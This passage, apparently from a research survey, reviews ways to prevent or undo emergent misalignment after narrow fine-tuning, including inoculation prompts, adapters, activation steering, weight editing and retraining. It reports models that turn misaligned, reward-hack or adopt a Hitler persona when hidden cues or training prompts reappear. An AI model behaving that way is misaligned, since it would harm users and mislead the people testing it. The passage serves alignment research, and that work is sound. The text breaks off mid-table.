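If every training example carries the same prompt, the model never sees the wanted trait without that prompt, and never sees an ordinary prompt answered without the unwanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add these missing cases with a method called stratified inoculation prompting, which needs a small set of clean examples that show only the wanted trait.

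In their main set-up, 5% of the examples are clean. For a training set of 1,000 examples, the developer uses each of 50 clean ones five times to fill 250 places, and fills the other 750 with mixed examples that show both traits. The mixed examples all get the inoculation prompt. The clean ones get a variety of other prompts, including neutral instructions, unrelated text and instructions not to show the unwanted trait.

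Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this on six pairs of traits in models with 7 to 70 billion weights, with three runs each. The pairs included French with capitals (the capitals were now unwanted) and technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. Compared with ordinary inoculation, the stratified version kept more of the wanted trait on average. In all six pairs, it also reduced the unwanted trait under prompts that didn't ask for it. Broad misalignment was lower in all three pairs with harmful advice.

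Part of the gain came from using the clean examples more often. When the researchers gave ordinary inoculation the same examples the same number of times, it improved but was still worse on both traits, so the varied prompts helped too. Even a single neutral prompt on the clean examples was better on average than inoculating everything, though it made the leak worse for one trait, a poetic style.

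The contrasting examples in the earlier toy model served much the same purpose, and stratified inoculation is partly interleaving. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained with the same extra clean examples but no inoculation prompt, so it can't show how much the inoculation still contributes.

If the developer mistakes mixed examples for clean ones, the unwanted trait returns quickly. Inoculating clean examples by mistake does little harm, even though the same error rate affects three times as many training places. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore advise treating an example as clean only when the unwanted trait is clearly absent. Even when clean examples made up only 1% of the training set, repeating them often reduced the leak substantially. But clean examples also have to show the wanted trait. In the French test, when the clean answers weren't in French, the model spoke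 little more French than before training.

By design, the model still shows the unwanted trait when given the exact inoculation prompt. Replacing some of the bad training answers under that prompt with clean ones weakens the trait roughly in proportion, so replacing half of them removes about half of the trait. Prompts that differ from the inoculation prompt can sometimes also bring the trait back, as *Conditional misalignment* found for ordinary inoculation.

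### An adapter in place of the prompt

A prompt can't bring out something that the model refuses to do or doesn't know how to do. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, get around this by supplying the trait with a LoRA adapter:

1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, and train a second adapter beside it on the data with both traits.
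3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

The first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. In one experiment, the task data was harmful advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to learn French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the first adapter on 5,000 ordinary chat answers that another model had rewritten to be extremely misaligned. These answers were on other subjects, so the developer doesn't need a matching bad example for each training example.

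In this experiment, the basic version reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did and kept about as much French. Across nine experiments, it suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. Riché and colleagues also tested two versions that learn when to weaken the first adapter. One suppressed the unwanted trait more than preventive steering did and kept about as much of the wanted one. The other kept about as much of the wanted trait as uncorrected training did, but suppressed the unwanted one only about as well as preventive steering. The confidence intervals are wide, so the average advantage over the best prompts or steering vectors is uncertain.

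The evidence is better for traits that a prompt can't bring out. In one of three such tests, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word, so the models never saw a readable French word in training. With all three versions of the method, the models learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop them from learning it. In another test, the unwanted trait was hate speech, which the model refused to write when prompted. The adapters suppressed it after training, but the inoculation prompts did not.

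Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English instruction with a new token that they trained while keeping the model frozen. This worked for reward hacking but not for sycophancy or harassment.

An inoculation adapter takes more compute than a prompt, but not much more. Training one on 5,000 examples would take about 0.7 GPU-hours at the speed Kaczér and colleagues reported for a 7-billion-weight model. A company could reuse the adapter whenever it fine-tunes the same model and expects the same trait. The medical company could train one on recipes and code filled with pointless warnings, which a language model could write cheaply. As with the prompt, though, the adapter might also keep the model from learning the caution the company wants in medical answers, so the company would have to check those as well as the recipes.

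## Can a model be corrected after the narrow training is done?

A developer may notice a spillover only after training, or may have downloaded a fine-tuned model whose training data is secret. Retraining with one of the corrections described earlier is then expensive or impossible. The developer can still shift the model's activations whenever it answers, edit the weights directly, or train the model briefly on good answers.

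### Steering the finished model

Steering a finished model means applying a vector whenever the model is used, while preventive steering applies one only during training.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty vector for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each user twice, once instructed to report the mistake truthfully and once instructed to deflect, so nobody had to write example answers.

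They averaged the activations at one layer over each answer, then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. This gave a direction v of length 1, pointing from dishonest towards honest, and a boundary m between the two groups. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gave nearly the same direction in this model.

While the model writes, each token's activations h have a position ρ = h·v along this direction. Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of changing it:

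| Method | Tokens it changes | New activations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift | All | h + k·v |
| Target | Those with ρ < m | h + (s − ρ)·v |
| Mirror | Those with ρ < m | h + 2α(m − ρ)·v |

Here k is the size of the shift, s is a position well inside the honest side, and α sets the strength of the mirror method. If m is 5 and α is 1, the mirror method moves a token at 2 to 8 and a token at 4.5 to 5.5, and leaves a token at 6 unchanged. It therefore makes the largest changes to the tokens whose activations look most dishonest. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues set α to 4, which pushes tokens much further past the boundary.

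To test the vector on emergent misalignment, they trained the model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror method, so more than half of the misalignment remained.

The steered model was nevertheless more honest than the original. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, the original scored 56.3% and the misaligned model 46.2%. Steering raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. Making a model more honest fixes only part of the problem, since a model can sincerely recommend a reckless investment. OpenAI's correction, which restored a helpful-assistant feature, brought misalignment below 1%, so the choice of trait probably matters a lot.

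The honesty vector came from the model before its financial training. A developer could therefore build a vector once from a trusted model and reuse it on later fine-tuned versions. However, this result comes from one model and one harmful dataset.

### What steering costs

Steering barely affects speed. Herbster and colleagues measured differences of about 1% in the time per token, which they attribute to noise. Steering can reduce general ability much more. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, at the steering strengths they chose for each trait.

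| Method | Steered towards honesty | Steered towards compassion |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Fixed shift | about 69 | about 75 |
| Target | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 78.9 | 82.1 |

The target method lost 16 points under honesty steering because it moved the activations for ordinary exam questions a long way, although the answers needed no correction. It moved them that far because they fell near the boundary or on its dishonest side. The mirror method barely moves activations close to the boundary, so it lost less.

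Steering also made the model less fluent. A judge model scored its coherence at 94 or 95 out of 100 without steering, and 87 to 89 when it was steered towards honesty. With the fixed shift, fluency worsened over long conversations, which a developer who tests only single answers would miss. Over ten turns of steering towards compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed shift, but stayed stable with the mirror method.

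The best layer also differed between models. It was layer 26 of 80 for honesty in Llama and layer 32 of 64 in a Qwen model, so a developer has to search again for each new model.

The vector can contain more than the intended trait. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) point out in *Steering by Influence* that averaging over contrasting examples also picks up unrelated concepts and noise, and that a few tokens can dominate the average. They gave more weight to the examples that contributed most to the concept, which improved steering and largely preserved the model's quality. If the medical company subtracted ordinary answers from overcautious ones, its vector would probably include length and a formal tone as well as caution.

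*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that a steering vector computed as the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its original can cause broad misalignment on unrelated tasks. The developer therefore has to repeat the general safety tests with steering switched on.

A developer who doesn't want to run extra code with every answer can build the correction into the weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes how to do this without training, by adding a rank-1 change to selected parts of the model. This change has the same form as the adapters that were enough to cause emergent misalignment.

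### Arithmetic with weights

Other edits start from the weights alone. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as

τ = fine-tuned weights − original weights.

The developer can then build a new model with

new weights = original weights + λ·τ.

Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights gives a vector, which can be multiplied by a number λ and added to the original weights. A λ of 1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and a value in between gives a weaker version of the fine-tuning. A negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction, which can make the model worse at the task or less likely to show a trait it learned in fine-tuning. Adding the vectors for two tasks to the original weights can produce one model that does both.

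In an early test, researchers trained GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, using separate validation data to choose how much to subtract. The original model's toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with almost no loss in its ability to predict ordinary text. Training the original on non-toxic comments lowered the rate only to 1.8%, and adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. The medical company could try this by training a copy of its model to add pointless warnings and subtracting that copy's task vector.

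Interpolation is simpler because it needs no second training run. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) mixes the two sets of weights:

merged weights = (1 − λ)·original weights + λ·fine-tuned weights.

Merging the fine-tuned model with the original is the same as scaling the task vector by λ. The paper reports that merging limits the loss of safety from fine-tuning while preserving performance on the new task, without extra data. This can work if a wanted skill survives a smaller update better than an unwanted trait does. But merging can't target the unwanted trait, and if medical caution and pointless warnings weaken at the same rate, the company gains nothing.

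### What happens when traits overlap?

Removing a trait can also remove something the developer wants to keep. Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning changes them by (3, 1). The direction for proper medical caution is (1, 0), and the direction for needless warnings is (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6, so they partly overlap.

The amount of the update along the unwanted direction is

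3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

Projecting it out means subtracting exactly that much:

(3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08).

The unwanted part is now zero, but the wanted part has fallen by about half, from 3 to 1.44. The edit has also changed the second number from 1 to −1.08, which could have side effects. Subtracting a task vector for needless warnings has the same effect, except that the developer has to guess how much to subtract.

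Other edits give different trade-offs:

| Edit | Remaining update | Wanted part | Unwanted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.6 |
| Halve the update | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Project out the unwanted direction | (1.44, −1.08) | 1.44 | 0 |
| Set the second number to zero | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.8 |
| Reverse the second number | (3, −2.25) | 3 | 0 |

To get the result in the last row, the developer has to know the wanted direction as well as the unwanted one. The push also has to get bigger as the overlap grows. If the cosine similarity were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the second number would have to be about −9.1. A push that large is risky in a real model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that combined task vectors can interact in ways that a linear calculation does not predict.

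Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks were mostly at nearly right angles to each other, but overlapped more when the tasks were similar, such as two kinds of digit recognition. Good and bad caution are also similar, so the medical company should expect their task vectors to have a large overlap.

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, found that subtracting a task vector (the change in a model's weights from training) can work better after removing the parts it shares with unrelated task vectors. They trained Llama-2-7B on toxic text and subtracted the task vector from the original model. The toxicity score on the ToxiGen benchmark fell only from 79.1 to 73.1, while the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 35.9 to 31.5. They then compared the toxic vector with those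 of seven unrelated models, including ones trained on physics and Roman history, and removed the parts they had in common. Subtracting the rest from the original model lowered the toxicity score to 32.1 and the average test score only to 34.2.

Plain subtraction worked much better on a second toxicity benchmark, where the score fell from 51.4 to 17.3, so its failure on ToxiGen may not be typical. The improved method depends on having enough other models to compare, and ability scores fell most when Damirchi and colleagues used only two.

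Overlap doesn't always cause a loss. The misalignment directions in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* had an average cosine similarity of 0.565 with the direction for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour, close to the 0.6 in the example. When the researchers removed this overlap from the directions before blocking them during training, broad misalignment was still 0%. But blocking the same directions in the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect, so a direction that works for steering may be useless for editing weights.

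Reducing overlap after training has also had limited success. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested ways to reduce the overlap between a model's safety update and the weights it uses for reasoning. One method of merging the two after training gave a modest improvement on only some tasks.

### Keeping the part that looks safe

If developers can't identify the unwanted direction, they can instead keep only changes that resemble the model's original alignment training. SafeLoRA, a method from 2024, estimates what that training did by subtracting the pre-trained weights from the finished assistant's weights. In layers where a new LoRA update differs too much from the resulting directions, it projects the update onto them. This requires no training or data, only the two earlier sets of weights (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements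 for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*).

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, developed a gentler version. They split an update into four parts, according to whether its input side and its output side match the alignment directions. They keep the part that matches on both sides and multiply each of the others by

γ = 1 / (1 + E/E_ref),

where E is the squared size of that part and E_ref is roughly the squared size of the part they keep. A part of equal size shrinks by half, and one with three times the squared size shrinks to a quarter.

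The table compares several methods tested on models trained with 19,000 useful examples of following instructions and 1,000 unsafe answers. It shows, in percent, how well the models followed instructions and how often they complied with harmful requests.

| Correction | Llama-3.2-3B: instructions | Llama-3.2-3B: harmful | Gemma-3-4B: instructions | Gemma-3-4B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.6 | 2.7 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
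| Fine-tuned, no correction | 83.0 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| Adding a safety task vector | 66.5 | 5.2 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 | 85.8 | 1.4 |

SafeLoRA worked well on Gemma but not at all on Llama, where its default threshold may have been a poor choice. Adding a safety vector made both models worse at following instructions than they were before fine-tuning. CSULoRA did best overall and kept about 60% of Llama's improvement and all of Gemma's.

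These results come from single runs on small models, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues detected refusals by searching for common phrases. The experiment measured compliance with harmful requests after training on unsafe answers. It did not test whether the methods prevent harmful answers to innocent questions or remove a harmless but annoying habit. The methods could easily fail for the medical company. Alignment training already teaches caution, so the needless warnings may lie in the directions that these methods preserve.

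Tests of a weight edit also need the usual coherence check. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a model that checks text for unsafe content, flagged many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) limits the damage by changing only the layers that fine-tuning has made less safe. It merges each of these with the same layer of a safety-trained model. On four language models, the paper reports a better balance of safety and performance than other defences. The developer first has to train the safe model, but can reuse it for different tasks.

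### A short course of good answers

The simplest correction is to train the model further on good examples. Training OpenAI's insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code removed most of its broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues caution that this result doesn't mean light training can fix every kind of misalignment.

The good examples used to correct a model don't have to match the bad ones closely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* took models made misaligned by bad answers from one combination of subject and task, such as financial tutoring, and trained them on good answers from each of 12 combinations. Almost every combination brought misalignment close to zero on 240 questions about a much wider range of subjects. The misalignment had spread unevenly between tasks, so the correction generalised more broadly than the original harm.

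Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how quickly the correction works and whether it lasts. They took 6,000 financial questions with risky answers and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe answers, then the risky answers again. Other runs began and ended with the safe answers. They used a minimal rank-1 adapter and a larger one, and regularly tested the models on the eight standard questions, with 50 answers to each.

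Misalignment rose sharply during the first round of training on risky answers. It fell almost immediately once training switched to safe answers, with a large drop after only 40 examples. The model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky answers. A few dozen safe examples appeared to have corrected the model and prevented the misalignment from returning.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment after adjusting each safe answer to about the length of its risky counterpart. The protection disappeared, and training on the risky answers made the realigned model misaligned again. They conclude that the difference in length largely explained the apparently rapid realignment. Safe answers could still realign the model, but they did not make it resistant to further training on risky ones. Training on medical advice produced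 similar results.

The experiment doesn't show why length mattered. A longer answer contains more tokens to learn from and has more room for qualifications that a judge model might reward. Either could make a small amount of training look more effective than its content alone would justify.

Earlier work had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights. Rao and colleagues also looked for this turn and saw one around step 200 of the first round, but the model's answers didn't change at the same time, and the turn didn't recur in later rounds. Developers therefore can't rely on it to tell whether realignment has worked.

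These results come mainly from one model and one financial dataset, and they don't overturn the finding that good answers from many subjects can reduce misalignment. But they are a reason for developers to match the lengths of good and bad answers before estimating how many examples are enough. A model with a low misalignment score may also become misaligned again in certain contexts, as *Conditional misalignment* found with a coding system prompt.

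Length would be especially a problem for the medical company, because warnings make answers longer. If it trained the model on short, clean recipes, the model might learn to write less and stop asking about kidney disease. To avoid this, the company could include good medical answers of normal length, and recipes as long as the overcautious ones. It wouldn't need to pay for new recipes, since the original assistant can still write them without the warnings.

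### What each correction needs

| Correction | Data | Access | Knowledge of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite | Activations, whenever the model runs | Has to name the trait or a useful opposite |
| Subtracting a task vector | Examples that show the unwanted trait | Original and fine-tuned weights | Has to name the trait |
| Interpolation | None for the edit | Original and fine-tuned weights | None |
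| SafeLoRA or CSULoRA | None for the edit | Pre-trained, assistant and adapter weights | None, but assumes that changes resembling alignment training are good |
| Training on good answers | Good answers, from tens to thousands | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Little, if the good answers cover enough behaviour |

All of these methods also need test questions, both to choose how strongly to apply the correction and to check what else has changed. For interpolation, the questions have to cover the trait the developer wants to remove, even though the edit itself doesn't target that trait.

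A developer who doesn't know what a model has learned can start by examining how training changed its weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes this approach because companies often release a model's weights but keep its training data private. Examining the change could help the developer find a trait to steer against or subtract.

Customers of a closed model usually can't access its activations or weights, so they can't steer or edit it themselves. If the provider offers fine-tuning, they can still train it on good answers.

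## Do the corrections remove the unwanted trait or only hide it?

Most of the tests described so far consist of general questions in an ordinary chat. A corrected model can pass these and still give harmful answers when a prompt resembles its training data or its training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* found this after mixing in good examples, after further training on good examples, and after inoculation prompting. All three corrections made misalignment rarer, but prompts like these usually still triggered some of it. The harmful answers then extended to subjects that the training data had never mentioned.

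### Good data mixed with bad

The researchers mixed the insecure-code examples with ordinary chat requests that GPT-4.1 had answered, varying the share of code. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on these mixtures, with three models for each mixture. They then asked each model the eight standard questions, with and without a system prompt telling it to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. They sampled 100 answers to each question and discarded those that contained substantial code.

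| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, ordinary | GPT-4.1, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have seen almost nothing wrong with either mixture. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% also made little difference to GPT-4o's rate of misalignment when the cue was present. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment. The average also hides odd results on single questions. When the user offered to grant one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment could fall as the share of insecure code rose, and extra training runs showed that this wasn't noise.

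Users might well type some of the cues. Telling the model that the user was a Python programmer raised misalignment moderately. For a DeepSeek model trained on a mixture containing bad security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. In another dataset, every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all other recipes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It also did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, where openly misaligned models do badly. The problem was less well hidden in GPT-4.1,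 which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

### Good data added afterwards

Further training on good answers worked much better. The researchers trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 ordinary chat examples. After all 10,000 examples, about 0.1% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 0.41% when it had to answer as a Python string.

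The cue therefore still had an effect, but 0.41% is only about ten answers out of at most 2,400, and in one model they came from only two of the eight questions. That is far less than the 22.3% left by mixing, though it could matter in a model that answers millions of coding questions. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment persisted under the coding prompt even after about 43,000 good examples.

### Harmless prompts that bring the trait back

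The researchers also trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Restoring that prompt brought misalignment back, but so did harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". A prompt describing an assistant that isn't afraid to offend people had an especially strong effect. None of these harmless prompts caused misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code.

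Their other inoculation experiment used a dataset from the team behind the bird-name study. The dataset has 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions includes an instruction to answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 trained on this data said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when told to answer in that format.

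Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly stopped the models from calling themselves Hitler in most of the ten runs. When the researchers restored the prompt, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time, far more often than models trained without it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back in up to 90% of answers in some runs and never in others. This result is weaker evidence against inoculation, because the same prompt raised the rate in the uninoculated models from 31% to 69%.

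The wording of the inoculation prompt greatly affected which later prompts brought the persona back. When the inoculation prompt was about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, only that prompt and close paraphrases of it did so. A developer would find it hard to know in advance which prompts would bring the persona back.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the English request with an invented token and varied the wording of the prompts around it. Every cue containing the token still raised misalignment. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often raised it too, though the size of the effect varied widely between runs.

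These results also qualify the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code to teach a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question was framed as material for a class. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, so the original finding largely holds for that model.

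### When clean data makes a trait stronger

In the experiments described so far, good data confined a trait that the bad data could teach by itself. Clarke and colleagues found that good data can also bring out a trait that the bad data barely teaches alone. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger. In the earlier bird-name experiment, adding examples with current bird names for other users raised the rate of the 19th-century persona for the user Michael from 8.1% to 71.9%.

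A similar experiment used only numbers. Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps had no such effect.

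The inoculation experiment is closer to what a developer might do. The bad examples came from *School of Reward Hacks*, with a training prompt that gave passing the grading script as the only goal. The clean examples were the model's own answers to other tasks in the same collection, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

| Training data | Misaligned, inoculation prompt | Misaligned, assistant prompt |
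|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 970 bad examples | 6.7% | close to the original |
| 194 bad and 776 clean examples | 15.7% | 4.5% |

With only a fifth as many bad examples, the rate under the inoculation prompt more than doubled. A similar prompt produced a rate of 9.5%. Clarke and colleagues report each run at the point in training where misalignment was highest, which inflates the figures slightly. But models trained only on clean examples reached just 5.4% when measured the same way, so that choice can't explain a rate of 15.7%.

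In the earlier two-feature regression, contrasting examples shifted the trait from one feature to the other, and the same seems to happen here. The two features are now the task (writing a list of numbers) and the cue (the name Michael). Training on bad examples alone tends to link the trait to the task, which an ordinary chat question doesn't contain. Adding clean examples links the trait to the cue instead.

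Clarke and colleagues express this with a formula for the share of the trait that appears on a chat question containing the cue:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

n_p is the number of bad examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to give weight to the task and the cue, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so 0.76 being close to the measured 72.0% isn't evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4B learned German from about 50,000 bad lists with no clean data.

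The prediction about similarity fits the experiments better. The table shows the results of the inoculation experiment when the researchers kept the 194 bad examples and changed the clean ones.

| Clean examples | Misaligned, inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
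| School maths | 6.0% |

In the bird-name experiment, the modern names of the same birds produced the strongest contrast, and general instructions had almost no effect. Interleaving varied chat data therefore seems less likely to create a hidden trait than using clean examples that differ from the bad ones only in the cue.

A developer who needs closely matching clean data could put the cue in those examples too, so that the cue no longer predicts the trait. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the number lists, the German disappeared in all nine settings they tried. *ContextLift*, described earlier, uses the same principle.

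Removing bad examples also works better than diluting them. Gemma showed the 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael after training on 600 archaic bird names and 20,000 current ones. With 100 archaic names and the same total number of examples, the rate was 7.7%.

When the bad data is enough to cause misalignment on its own, adding clean data can confine the misalignment to certain prompts, as *Conditional misalignment* describes. Clarke and colleagues put a meaningless tag on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and mixed in 30,000 general instructions without the tag. The model gave misaligned answers 39–44% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% of the time without it. In a smaller test with no tag, the same clean data reduced misalignment from 19–25% to 3.4–6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. Clean data can therefore work well when nothing in the prompt distinguishes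 the bad examples from the clean ones.

### Is part of the benefit an artefact?

An inoculation prompt marks the bad examples very clearly, but the irrelevant fixed prompts that Riché and Warncke tested could also make a trait conditional on the prompt. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time after ordinary training, and 5% of the time after training with an inoculation prompt that the researchers then remove. Part of that fall may come from testing the model without a sentence that it saw in every training example, so an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the planet Venus, might also have produced some of the fall.

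Their experiments support this for emergent misalignment. Training under one harmless system prompt and testing under another was enough to lower misalignment from insecure code and from reward hacking. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt, which makes it a less reliable cue, removed most of its benefit on the reward-hacking data. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found a similar effect with a neutral training prompt that named only the subject, such as sports advice. Restoring that prompt brought back about as much misalignment as restoring a real inoculation prompt.

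But irrelevant prompts did not suppress either trait in the experiment with Spanish and capitals. Riché and Warncke couldn't determine how much of the benefit is an artefact, but they think inoculation mainly targets the unwanted trait when it works well. A researcher can estimate the artefact by training a control model with an irrelevant fixed prompt and comparing it with the inoculated model.

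### Inside inoculated models

In a study posted on an online forum, an independent researcher tested whether the trait was still present inside inoculated models. The researcher trained copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice. Without a correction, 37.4% of answers to non-medical questions were misaligned. When training included the "malicious, evil" prompt, the rate was 3.6%, about the same as the original model's.

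Without the training prompt, the inoculated model also seemed to have learned nothing from the bad medical advice. A judge scored how closely each model's answers to new medical questions resembled that advice, from 0 to 1. The uncorrected model scored 0.77 and the inoculated model scored 0.05, but the inoculated model's score rose to 0.79 when the training prompt was restored. It had learned the narrow behaviour in full but showed almost none of it without the prompt. Inoculation can therefore suppress a narrow behaviour that a developer wants to keep, although in earlier experiments on other datasets, inoculated models still showed the narrow behaviour without the prompt.

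The activations changed in the same way. The researcher measured how far each model had moved along a direction that separates the misaligned model from the original. Restoring the training prompt moved the inoculated model from the position of a model trained on good medical advice to about halfway towards the misaligned one. The good-advice model had already moved 61% of the way along this direction, so the direction reflects a lot of ordinary medical training as well as misalignment.

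With its training prompt restored, the inoculated model gave misaligned answers to 36.8% of the standard questions. In a control test with the same prompt, the original model, which had no bad training, did so on 39.7%. The high rate therefore shows that the model follows an instruction to be evil, and isn't evidence that training added anything.

The irrelevant prompts did worse by this standard. One model trained with neutral facts in its prompt, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all", gave misaligned answers 22.6% of the time when the researcher put those facts back in the prompt, compared with 0.2% for the original model. New facts about the Sahara or pianos had nearly the same effect, while an instruction to use complete sentences had none. Real system prompts often contain facts, such as the date or the customer's subscription, so a developer who chose an irrelevant training prompt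 because it sounded safer could end up with a model that gives misaligned answers when its prompt includes such facts. This study covers one model and one dataset, and harmless prompts did not affect its "malicious, evil" model, though they did affect the GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which prompts will bring a trait back. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice with the same "malicious, evil" prompt. The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

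For each test prompt, they recorded the model's activations just before it answered and compared them with its average activations on the training examples. The table shows how well this similarity and the similarity of the wording each predicted the strength of a prompt, measured by rank correlation.

| Trait and model | Similar activations | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.67 |
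| Misalignment, 14 billion weights | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion weights | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion weights | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Prompts with an opposite or unrelated meaning can set off a trait, perhaps because the model represents them much as it represents the training prompt. The evidence for this is only correlational. Still, a developer with access to the model's activations could score thousands of candidate prompts by this similarity and generate answers only for the most suspicious.

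### What reduces the remainder?

*Conditional misalignment* doesn't advise developers to give up the corrections. Most prompts contain no cue, so a model that misbehaves only when given one does less harm than a model that misbehaves everywhere. The corrections also tend to lower the rate of misalignment when a cue is present. Coding cues raised misalignment to 65% in GPT-4o trained on insecure code without correction, compared with 22% to 25% after mixing, though the cues may not have been identical. The Hitler experiment is an exception, because restoring the inoculation prompt produced the persona more often than training without that prompt did.

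On-policy data can further reduce the misalignment that remains. In these experiments, the model wrote its own bad answers under the inoculation prompt and was then trained on them with the same prompt. The table shows the misalignment rate when the test prompt repeated or closely imitated the training prompt.

| Model and training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
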